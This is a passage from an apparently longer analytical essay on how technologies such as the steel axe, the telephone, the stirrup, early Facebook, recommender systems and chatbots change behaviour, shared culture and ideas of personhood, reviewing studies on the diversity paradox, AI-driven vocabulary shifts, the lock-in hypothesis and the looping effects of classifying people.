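One version of Eckles's worry, that mental health may have been worsening in proportion to its starting level rather than by equal amounts, would change the estimate only slightly. If student depression rates of 27% at the early colleges and 25% at the late ones both rose by a tenth, they would reach 29.7% and 27.5%. The gap would grow by only 0.2 points, a tenth of the estimated effect. The problem would be larger if students at elite universities were also adopting other internet services sooner, which he thinks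 likely.

Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. Students with longer exposure again had worse mental health. They estimate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, but this assumes that its effect stayed the same for fifteen years, even though almost everything on the site changed.

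Early Facebook had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content, so any effect it had on students in 2004 and 2005 did not come from a recommender selecting what they saw.

### The telephone and the stirrup

The telephone changed private life less than many people expected. Claude Fischer's *America Calling* (1992) follows its spread up to 1940, partly through the records of three towns in northern California. For decades telephone companies sold it as a tool for business and household errands, and some tried to discourage chatting, but customers did it anyway, especially women and farm families. Fischer found that they mostly used the telephone to keep up with people they already knew and to do more of what they had been doing before. Local life did not decline, and people did not obviously become more isolated or restless.

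The companies failed to foresee how people would use their invention, but the users were not surprised. They had wanted to talk to their friends, and the invention gave them a convenient way to do it. The historical argument therefore needs an effect that neither the makers nor the users intended.

Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup allowed a rider to charge with a lance without being knocked off his horse. On his account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw the value of such cavalry in the eighth century. Horses and armour were expensive, so Martel seized church land and gave it to warriors who would fight on horseback. White argued that this led to feudalism, in which men held land in return for military service, and eventually to the culture of knighthood.

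Little of this argument has held up. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked it in a 1963 review, and in 1970 Bernard Bachrach argued that Martel's armies relied mainly on foot soldiers and sieges. There is little evidence that his riders used the lance as White described, a technique that became common only centuries later. Peoples elsewhere had long used stirrups without becoming feudal. Many medievalists now doubt that "feudalism" is a useful name for how land and service worked in the period.

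White's theory is a standard example of technological determinism, the view that a technology's own properties largely determine how society changes. White was more careful than this label implies, and wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". His critics thought he forgot this in his account of the stirrup.

Others have argued against determinism more generally. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that users help to decide what a technology is. For example, makers offered the air-filled bicycle tyre as a cure for vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until it won races. After that, they saw it as a way to go faster. But a technology can still make some outcomes easier than others, whatever its users think of it. A Yir Yoront woman who had her own steel axe, for instance, did not have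 to ask her husband for one.

### How the changes came about

In the better-supported cases, a technology changed people's circumstances and they responded in ways that made sense to them. Both the circumstances and what might have prevented the change differed from case to case.

Some technologies made certain activities easier. Axes helped people collect honey, and cars helped young people get away from their parents. Machines in the home also changed how people divided their time, because washing more clothes became easier than agreeing to leave them dirty. These changes depend on what people already want. The Siriono, for example, liked mead before they had axes to help them collect honey for it.

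Authority shifted when people no longer had to ask permission, and the shift depended on who received the tool. If the missionaries had given steel axes only to older men, those men might have become more powerful, because everyone else would have wanted to borrow the better axes. Similarly, when a teenager can ask a chatbot about sex or religion instead of asking a parent, the effect on the parent's authority will depend partly on what the teenager can ask and who else has access.

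Television changed people by showing them lives to copy, so its effect depended on the content. Novelas about large families might not have lowered births, and might even have raised them. Early Facebook also showed students other people's lives, but the evidence suggests that students compared themselves with what they saw. Of these technologies, the ones that show people other lives are the most like recommenders, because a feed largely determines whose lives its users see.

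### Selected cases and repeated alarms

Anyone writing about technology and society is likely to choose inventions that had large social effects, such as the axe, over ones that didn't, such as the zip fastener. If five out of a hundred inventions transformed family life, a historian could fill a book with those five, and its readers would think that inventions usually do this. The cases above can show that unplanned change is possible, but not how likely it is in general or how likely AI is to cause it.

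This objection applies most to the axe and the stirrup, which became famous because their stories were so striking. It applies less to Globo, Indian cable and Facebook, which economists studied partly because they arrived in different places at different times. But researchers who find no effect may have trouble publishing, as they do with nudges, so even these studies probably give too dramatic a picture. A fairer test would choose a list of technologies before looking at their effects. Fischer came close by choosing something as ordinary as the telephone.

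A separate objection is that people have worried about almost every new medium, including radio, which few people today would call a threat to children. Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) begins with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who studied several hundred American children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

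Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular among young people and causes alarm. Politicians, under pressure to act, ask scientists for evidence. The scientists start almost from scratch, with little theory carried over from the last technology, and work too slowly to settle anything. Then a newer technology arrives, attention moves to it, and the cycle begins again. She was writing about social media, after earlier cycles with radio, television and video games.

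The cycle is a good reason to give little weight to alarm itself, and it helps explain why so much of the evidence is poor. Eckles complains of graphs that show teenagers' mental health getting worse, with a vertical line marking when some technology appeared. The Lynds' court records and Sharp's account of the axe have the same weakness, since both lack a comparison with people without the technology.

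But repeated alarm about new technologies doesn't mean that nothing changed. Critics of a medium may worry about the wrong thing, or may stop worrying because everyone has got used to the change. Parents in Muncie who feared that cars would end their supervision of courtship were largely right, even if dating began without cars. In Brazil, by contrast, a large effect on family size came from programmes that few people had connected with birth rates. The number of past panics is evidence about the people who panicked, so finding out what a technology did still requires comparing places with and without it.

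### Which cases contain a feedback loop

Several of these cases contain a feedback loop in which people's responses could strengthen or alter the original change, though none works quite like a recommender.

| Technology | Possible feedback loop |
|---|---|
| Steel axe | Fewer traders came to the festivals, which gave others less reason to come |
| Household appliances | Cleaner homes raised the standard that neighbours tried to meet |
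| Car | More drivers led to more roads and roadside entertainment, which made a car more useful |
| Brazilian novelas | Audience ratings influenced later episodes |
| Indian cable | Ratings again, though a few newly connected villages would barely affect them |
| Early Facebook | Students posted in response to what other students had posted |
| Telephone | Companies noticed that people liked to chat and began to advertise it |
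| Stirrup | None in White's argument, which runs in one direction |

None of the studies measured how much these loops contributed. La Ferrara and colleagues, for instance, estimated how births changed when Globo's signal arrived, and would have found the same fall if the network had written every novela years in advance. Most of the loops also run through other people rather than the technology. For example, neighbours' cleaner shirts can raise a household's standards without changing how its washing machine works.

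The novelas and the telephone most resemble a recommender, because in both cases a company watched what people did and changed what it offered them. The telephone companies took decades to start advertising the telephone for conversation. Globo was much quicker, because its writers were still working on a novela while it aired and could expand a popular character's part within weeks. But every viewer in Brazil saw the same new episode, so Globo could not give more quarrels to a woman who watched only for those without giving them to everyone else.

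## Effects of recommendation and generated text on shared culture

Many researchers worry that feeds cause homogenisation, a fall in the variety of choices, expressions or ideas across a population. Feeds might instead make people's tastes diverge, because two people who open the same video app see different things, unlike Globo's viewers. Studies of individuals can't show which is happening, because a population can lose variety while each of its members gains some.

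### How machines take part in culture

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect their behaviour. They argue that it evolves roughly as species do. People come up with different songs, recipes and opinions (variation), pass them on (transmission) and adopt some more than others (selection). In their view, AI now takes part in all three processes.

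Machines can add variety to a culture, as AlphaGo did. The program learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. Players copied some of the program's ideas and also found moves that neither they nor AlphaGo had used before.

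Chatbots take part in cultural transmission. A student who asks one to explain a poem learns from a program that learned from human writing. Recommenders take part in cultural selection. When a shop suggests a book to one customer because another with similar tastes liked it, the shop influences which existing books spread.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

Suppose four people each listen to a single, different artist. A recommender then introduces all four to the same two stars, and each person starts splitting their listening equally between those two stars.

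| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artists each person plays | 1 | 2 |
| Artists the four people play between them | 4 | 2 |
| Most-played artist's share of all plays | 25% | 50% |

The recommender has broadened each listener's taste, but the four original artists have lost their audience. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated an online shop to study feedback loops between a recommender and its customers. They started from the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers, sorted into 1,561 product categories. The simulated customers chose some purchases from the recommender's top 20 suggestions and the rest from a list that mixed popular products, things they had bought before and a few random items. The recommender retrained every month for two simulated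 years.

The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is zero when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches one when nearly all go to one product. They compared customers who ignored the recommender with customers who always followed it. Following it lowered the average individual's Gini by 11 to 35%, depending on the recommender, which means individuals spread their purchases more evenly. But for most recommenders, the whole population's purchases became more concentrated.

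The size of this effect depended on the recommendation software. LightGCN suggested only the 20 most popular products and more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. NeuMF, the most accurate of those tested, reduced the overlap by up to a third and left collective diversity about where it would have been without recommendations, so at least in this simulation, recommendations could be accurate without making purchases less varied overall.

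The same team revised its view in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). It added listening records from the music site Last.fm and tracked diversity through the two years instead of measuring it only at the end. Individual diversity fell over time no matter how often people followed recommendations. The team concluded that the apparent gain for individuals was "illusory".

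That conclusion goes too far. Companies use holdout groups to compare people who follow recommendations with people who don't, and this comparison is the better way to find out what recommendations change. By that comparison, following recommendations still made each person's consumption more evenly spread after two years, clearly for music and slightly for shopping. The decline over time appeared at every level of use tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. The simulated people's own choices already favoured popular items and things they had consumed before.

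The measure can also mislead, because an individual's Gini covers only the products that person has bought. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and tea ten times scores zero, the most diverse score possible. If she then tries three new products once each, her score rises to about 0.47, which indicates less diversity even though she has bought a wider range of products.

The 2026 results for whole populations are more informative. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini for Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. When the share of recommended purchases rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Concentration changed much less in the music data. There, ItemKNN, an older method that suggests items similar to a person's past choices, brought new listeners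 to little-known artists. Niche items can therefore gain from recommendations, although in the 2025 simulation their extra sales came mostly from customers who already bought them.

Simulated shoppers have no budgets or brand loyalty, so these results need checking against the behavior of real shoppers. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found the paradox on a real shopping site. They also cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the variety of what individual users listened to.

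### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more than people do, which gave researchers a way to trace its influence on language. Written text is poor evidence of this influence because authors can paste in words they would never say. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore studied speech. The study now extends to April 2026 and covers 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier judged to be unscripted.

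The researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and whose use had followed the same course before its release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (95% interval 22 to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on various earlier dates, they found no such rise.

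*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found that words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average in 17 science and technology podcasts after 2022, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. But "crucial" and "realm", which chatbots also favour, became less common, and the paper leaves open whether AI caused the overall rise. The absolute changes were small. "Delve", for example, rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, an increase that was not statistically significant by itself.

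Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. They asked 496 people to play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imaginary human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect is about as large as the effect people have on each other's vocabulary in conversation. The experiment took one session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

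Some of these words have already become less common. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its expected level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports the same split in scientific abstracts. "Delve" and "intricate" declined soon after researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT in early 2024, while "significant", which attracts less suspicion, kept rising.

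This is negative feedback because people avoid a word once it makes them sound like a chatbot. OpenAI's later models also use "delve" less. But this feedback affects only words that people notice. An author may delete every "delve" from a generated abstract and leave the rest unchanged, so a decline in words known as signs of chatbot use doesn't show that people are relying on chatbots less.

Scientific writing was also becoming more uniform before chatbots arrived. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained software to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. The software's accuracy score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the period studied, mostly around 2016, when machine translation improved. The drop after chatbots appeared was smaller and not statistically significant. Papers by Chinese speakers stayed as easy to identify or became easier.

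### Writing suggestions and borrowed ideas

Software that completes sentences can influence both what people write about and the words they choose. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some wrote without suggestions, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

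| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American essays (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Software's accuracy at guessing the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, using only the emails | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian celebrity | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |

The emails contained no cultural references, such as biryani or Bollywood stars, that could identify the writer, so the suggestions must have affected style too. Indian essays also moved closer to unaided American ones than American essays moved to unaided Indian ones. One Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions also mentioned lamps, but the rest was mostly about family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, which would also fit a description of Christmas.

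The study is small, and the difference in celebrities could easily be due to chance. The researchers also treated 6,960 comparisons between pairs of essays as independent, although the essays came from only 118 people, which makes the rise in similarity look more certain than it is. About half of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays came from the software, so the study shows that the finished essays became more alike, but not that anyone would later write differently without help.

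The results resemble the diversity paradox in one respect. The suggestions increased the range of words within each Indian essay to the American level but made the essays as a group more alike.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of this trade-off. In the experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story, either alone or with the option to ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing which had involved AI. They rated stories by writers offered five ideas as 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, meaning more suitable for publication, than those written without AI. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

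But the stories of writers who could use AI were more alike. Similarity rose by less than one point on a 100-point scale, though unaided stories differed by only about eight points on that scale. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by doing something that leaves the group worse off. Accepting an idea from AI improves a writer's story but narrows the choice of stories for readers.

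Later work supports the basic result. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI were slightly more creative than people working alone (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86 standard deviations).

The loss of variety seems to depend on when people use AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested this with metaphors and found the loss mainly when AI supplied the ideas, while variety survived when people kept thinking up the metaphors themselves. The most varied metaphors came from non-native English speakers who worked in their own language, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had everyone write in English.

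People can also restore some variety by editing. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), most participants who used AI began with very similar drafts. Their stories steadily grew apart as they worked, but remained less diverse than stories people wrote alone. People in a hurry may skip the editing. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments leave a person in charge of the whole task, while newer systems can do much of the writing. If people hand over more of the work, the loss of variety may be greater than the older experiments found.

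### From words to opinions

A person who starts saying "mug" instead of "cup" has not changed her beliefs. Yakura told *Communications of the ACM* in *Role Reversals* that a shift in language can in turn change how people think, but neither the podcast analysis nor the picture game tested that. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the style more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same.

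Other experiments suggest that content can change as well. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which writing with AI influenced the views and judgements people expressed. People may not fully hold the views they express, since a tired writer may accept a sentence she only half agrees with. But her reservations don't appear in the text that others read and that later models may be trained on.

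### The lock-in hypothesis

If models learn from people who have learned from models, people could hear their own opinions repeated back and mistake them for independent confirmation. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade, whereas Lanier uses the term for software designs.

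In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making measurements with random errors. An AI combines everyone's estimates and sends the result to everyone, and each person then combines it with her own measurements. She treats the AI as an independent source, although its answer already includes her earlier estimate. The AI then collects her updated estimate and counts the same evidence again.

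The strength of this loop depends on three numbers. *N* − 1 is the number of people, *λ*₁ is how much weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and *λ*₂ is how much weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of one means full trust. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the old evidence by:

(*N* − 1) · *λ*₁ · *λ*₂

If this number is 0.9, each measurement eventually counts about ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). People become too confident, but new measurements still lead them to the truth. If it is 1.1, the first measurements count 117 times as much after 50 trips, and their weight keeps growing. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh them, so the group becomes certain of whatever its early errors suggested. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value when the number is above one. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1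 are enough to push it above one.

The proof doesn't show how wrong the group will be. An estimate that misses by a millionth counts as false, and a large group with good early measurements might miss by very little. The result also depends on the AI adding up people's confidence, which would be sensible if their evidence were independent. If the AI averaged their confidence instead, *λ*₁ would be 0.01 for 100 people and the multiplier would equal *λ*₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, and that fact-checking can counteract the loop, as can knowledge that models acquire independently of people.

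The researchers next simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the result shows how language models follow such instructions, and real people may be more stubborn.

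For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

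Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three version changes that could be studied. When the most active users were followed individually, the version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may simply be better at certain tasks, so people use it for a narrower range of things. The topics people type about are also a rough measure of their beliefs. A woman who asks ten questions about one religion might have more doubts than someone who asks one question about each of ten religions.

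People may also behave differently when they know that a model is learning from them. Communications of the ACM describes a bargaining experiment in which participants who thought their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this cost them money, because they wanted to teach it fairness. A model trained on their choices may therefore learn a stricter standard of fairness than the one people usually follow.

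A randomised experiment would give better evidence of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others, much as Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds on X. This could show whether the answers narrow the range of people's views. To find out whether the next model learns that narrower range and passes it on, researchers would also need to control that model's training data.

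## How technology can change what it means to be a person

People can come to write and shop more alike without changing their idea of what a person is. Lanier's best-known warning is about that idea. The first part of *You Are Not a Gadget*, by Lanier (2010), has the title "What Is a Person?", and the book argues that badly designed software is teaching people to give a smaller answer. The warning combines three claims:

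- Technology changes what people do.
- Technology changes what people want and how they understand themselves.
- Technology changes what a society counts as a person, including whom it trusts to choose, reflect and answer for themselves.

The woman with the recipe could watch more arguments without starting to want them or describing herself as someone who loves drama. A change in society's idea of a person would appear in laws and institutions. For example, English law once gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, until Parliament ended this with acts in 1870 and 1882. The acts changed what a married woman could do, and be held responsible for, in her own name, regardless of how wives had seen themselves before. Experiments on feeds mostly measure behaviour, so they provide little evidence about self-image and almost none about institutions.

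### Musical notes and relationship statuses

In Lanier's argument, a designer first gives a computer a simplified picture of something. Lock-in then makes the picture too difficult to replace, and people adjust their own ideas to fit it.

Lanier's main example is MIDI, a standard that the synthesizer designer Dave Smith devised in the early 1980s so that one keyboard could control several synthesizers. MIDI represents music as events such as pressing and releasing a key, which suits a piano better than a singer or a saxophonist. So many instruments and programs came to rely on it that attempts to replace it failed. Lanier argues that before MIDI a note was a loose idea, which two musicians could write down slightly differently from the same recording, and that software made it rigid. He worries that people are becoming like MIDI notes, "overly defined" and limited to what a computer can represent.

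MIDI is a weaker example than he suggests. It has always included a message for bending a note's pitch, and a musician who finds MIDI too crude can record a voice instead. In 2020 the music industry introduced MIDI 2.0, which represents performances much more finely and still works with older equipment. The update took almost forty years, so the lock-in was real, but singers continued to slide between notes during that time.

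The last step, in which people adjust their ideas, also needs separate evidence, because lock-in can happen without it. Some London Underground tunnels are too narrow for air-conditioned trains, so passengers still suffer from a decision made more than a century ago, but they have not come to believe that trains should be hot. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lanier regretted using "lock-in" both for designs becoming hard to change and for people's ideas changing to fit them. He had earlier used "sedimentation" for what happens when a digital representation of an idea starts to change the idea. His claim about people depends on sedimentation, and lock-in only explains why the change would be hard to undo.

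Lanier's example of sedimentation in people is the social network profile. Suppose two people have been dating for a month and haven't discussed whether they're a couple. One of them picks "in a relationship" from Facebook's list of statuses, and their friends congratulate them. In *Q & A*, an interview with The Georgia Straight, Lanier said that people begin to think of their lives in such categories because they deal with everyone through them. A tax return also reduces a person to a few categories, but people don't socialize through it.

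Lanier relied mainly on his own observations. He thought that adults with jobs and families were fairly safe and that teenagers were at risk, because a sixteen-year-old whose past is online can't move to a new town and become someone else. Comparing people who joined at different ages could test this, but he didn't do it. Ehrenreich, in *Jaron Lanier*, a review in the Los Angeles Times, objected that most writers he knew used Facebook and few had reduced their creative work to status updates. A commentator for the broadcaster RFE/RL pointed out that people at a cocktail party also shake hands eagerly and exchange platitudes. They do, but they can change the subject, while Facebook users can only choose a status from the site's list.

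### How people respond to being classified

Lanier's last step could happen through what the philosopher Ian Hacking calls the looping effect. In *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, he argues that classifying people changes them, and that the classification then has to change as well.

Hacking's main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. At first, their patients had two or three personalities. Television talk shows spread the idea, therapists encouraged further personalities to appear, and within a decade the average patient had 17. The higher number then became part of the standard description. In 1986 Hacking wrote that people with split personalities would never have their own bars, as gay people did, but in 1991 he went to a bar for people with split personalities.

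Hacking claims that in 1955, having multiple personalities was not "a way to be a person". Nobody understood themselves, or dealt with friends and employers, in those terms. This claim is narrower than saying nobody had multiple personalities before 1970, which people still debate and Hacking thinks is pointless to argue about. He also says that high-functioning autism was not then a way to be a person, although he has no doubt that some people had it in 1950. A label can therefore change people even when it is accurate. The woman with the recipe may always have enjoyed other people's quarrels, but having a name for this could still change how she lives.

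With a recommender, the looping effect would go like this:

1. The app infers from her taps that she belongs with viewers who like confrontation.
2. She notices the inference, perhaps from an advertisement or a heading such as "Because you love drama".
3. She takes it as a discovery about herself.
4. She acts on it by following more such accounts and telling her friends that this is her thing.
5. The app records what she does and updates its picture of her and of the group.

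The update to the group is what Hacking means by a moving target. Suppose members of the group spend 40% of their viewing time on arguments, and this rises to 50% once they learn how the app has classified them. The app then updates its profile of a typical member and will show more arguments to the next person it puts in the group.

This differs from the feedback loop in her feed, which can work even if she never wonders why she sees what she sees. Many recommenders represent a user as a long list of unlabelled numbers, so there may be no description for her to recognise herself in. But companies sometimes label their users. In 2022, Spotify's annual summary gave each listener one of 16 "listening personalities", such as the Replayer.

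### Do people believe their profiles?

The best evidence on whether people adopt an algorithm's description of them comes from advertising. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of advertisements targeted using people's online behaviour. People who received a targeted advertisement for a "green" product felt more environmentally conscious, and this change in self-image affected what they intended to buy and how they behaved in related ways. The effect occurred only when participants knew that the advertisement was based on their browsing (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, 2016). The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, compares the effect to an older finding that donors are more likely to give again after someone calls them "charitable".

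Summers and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the label fit something people already did. An advertisement would not persuade a committed indoor person that she loved hiking, but one that correctly implied she disliked the outdoors could make her feel even less outdoorsy. This suggests that profiles exaggerate existing traits rather than create new ones. The experiments mostly tested pleasant labels, like "sophisticated", and were too short to show whether anyone still believed them a month later.

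*Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), which summarises research on algorithmic feedback, also reports that the effect depends on how people explain the recommendations they see. Someone who thinks a recommendation reflects her personality may learn something about herself from it, while someone who blames a software update will not. This creates a problem for transparency, because telling people why an app chose a video makes the influence less hidden but also gives them the label that the looping effect requires.

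Some people trust a profile that software has made of them more than their own memory. *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025) showed 14 people maps of the interests that software had inferred from their viewing history, and nine thought the results were accurate. One was surprised by the gap "between my perception and my actual self", and by "actual self" she meant the one on the map. But her viewing history also included what the recommender had put in front of her, so the map may partly have reflected the recommender's choices. Seeing the maps also led 12 of the 14 to consider whether their viewing matched their goals.

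*Machines looping me* (2025), by Bogdan-Andrei Lungu of Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania, examines what happens when this process repeats. Lungu argues that machine-learning systems build a digital double of each person and keep rebuilding it from the results of their own earlier operations, and calls this the "recursivisation of personhood". The article's case study is mental health chatbots. A man might tell a chatbot that he is sleeping badly, and it might classify the problem as anxiety and ask about his worries. After he describes some, later conversations start from a record that contains much more about anxiety than about the noisy street outside his window.

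A human therapist can make the same mistake, and the patients Hacking describes suffered from it. But they could also meet a sceptic, such as a doctor in Ontario who asks any patient claiming several personalities for her health insurance card and tells her that he is treating the person in the photograph. The man with the noisy street gets no second opinion unless he seeks one. Lungu's case study shows how a system could narrow someone's picture of himself, but not how often this happens. None of the experiments on self-image tested the full loop, in which a label in a profile changes the person and that change then affects the next version of the profile.

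People also push back. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a laboratory experiment that participants, even older ones who might be expected to be naive about algorithms, changed their behaviour when they thought it would get them better recommendations. In a survey, people described both helping the algorithms in their own apps and hiding things from them. The woman could scroll quickly past an argument she wanted to see because she didn't want fifty more. This would protect her feed, but she would be acting with the profile in mind.

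Hacking counts resistance as part of the process, and his main example is gay people taking control of a classification that doctors had invented. They could organise because the category had a public name. Users have also changed visible categories online. In 2014, for example, Facebook responded to demand by adding about fifty gender options. Campaigning against a category that exists only as a pattern of numbers is much harder, because its members don't know who else is in it.

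### Has society's idea of a person changed?

Hacking's "way to be a person" mostly concerns how people understand themselves and live with others. Some writers make a larger claim, with more speculative arguments, that society is changing what it counts as a person. Ortiz Freuler (2023) argues that the individual is becoming less important as a category in human rights, because institutions increasingly use data to sort people into groups and act on the groups. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) similarly objects that recommenders reduce identity to a profile of past behaviour. The foreword to Frischmann and Selinger's *Reengineering Humanity* expresses the fear that people will come to see themselves as instruments to engineer and optimise, and notes that this worry is as old as machines.

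Lanier went further in a later book, *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*, where he compared social media to a religion with its own view of "what it means to be a person". He wrote that people who live as if there were nothing special inside them gradually start to believe it. In the Catholic magazine *America*, Santiago Ramos replied that people need reasons to believe they are special, not just the desire to believe it. Lanier also says in *You Are Not a Gadget* that he can't define a person, and he calls being one "a quest, a mystery, a leap of faith". Without a definition, it is hard to say when software has reduced anyone, or what evidence would show that it hadn't.

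By contrast, the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, treats people as able to answer for themselves: they can contest certain fully automated decisions and explain their point of view to a human. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which few video recommendations have, but legislators created it in response to profiling.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offers a clearer standard than Lanier's. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he argued that persons, unlike other creatures, care which of their desires move them to act. A man may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a creature without such preferences a wanton, and his examples included animals and very young children. On this view, technology would threaten personhood if it made people stop caring which desires they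 acted on.

A feed that learns only from taps treats its users rather like wantons, because it records which desire they acted on but not whether they wanted to act on it. People can be treated this way without becoming wantons. The smartphone users who chose strict time limits for themselves still cared which desires they acted on, since a wanton would have no reason to set a limit.

### When is the change a wrong?

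Technology can change people without wronging them, and often improves them. For example, a listener might join a music app at fifteen with no strong tastes. The app plays him various songs, and he skips slow electronic music least, so it plays him more of that. At twenty-three he loves it, goes to concerts and is glad to have found it. Nobody planned this, and without the app he might have taken up folk music instead.

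By Frankfurt's standard, the listener's taste is his own. He wants to hear the music and is happy to want it, whereas the woman with the recipe may wish she could lose interest in arguments. Frankfurt did not think it mattered where a desire came from, provided the person identified with it. But the process that produced the listener's desire could also have produced his approval of it. If the app had also played him podcasts about how superior electronic music is, his approval would be weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

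Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies similar ideas to recommenders. Brown argues that they frustrate people's desires about their own desires by learning from uninformative behaviour, but can also help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. Brown adds that if past choices are part of who someone is, the recommendations behind those choices have helped to make that person. If so, the listener can't compare himself with a real self that the app never touched, because the app has influenced his choices for eight years.

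Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines where desires come from. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished it from preferences people form by deliberately training themselves to want what they can have, or by trying the alternatives. One sign of sour grapes is that a person's ranking of two options reverses merely because one is out of reach.

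The listener doesn't fit this well, since he could search for a string quartet at any time. But he can't search for music he has never heard of, so the app may have limited his options in practice. He could test his taste by listening to other kinds of music for a few months. If he still preferred slow electronic music, that would be some evidence that the preference wasn't merely adaptive, though eight years of habit might make everything else sound strange at first.

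Lanier described a better case of sour grapes to The Georgia Straight. In 2010, he said, only people with technical skill could really control their privacy settings on Facebook. Others could learn to program or accept less privacy, so they decided they didn't mind. If they would object once the settings became simple, their earlier indifference shouldn't count as consent.

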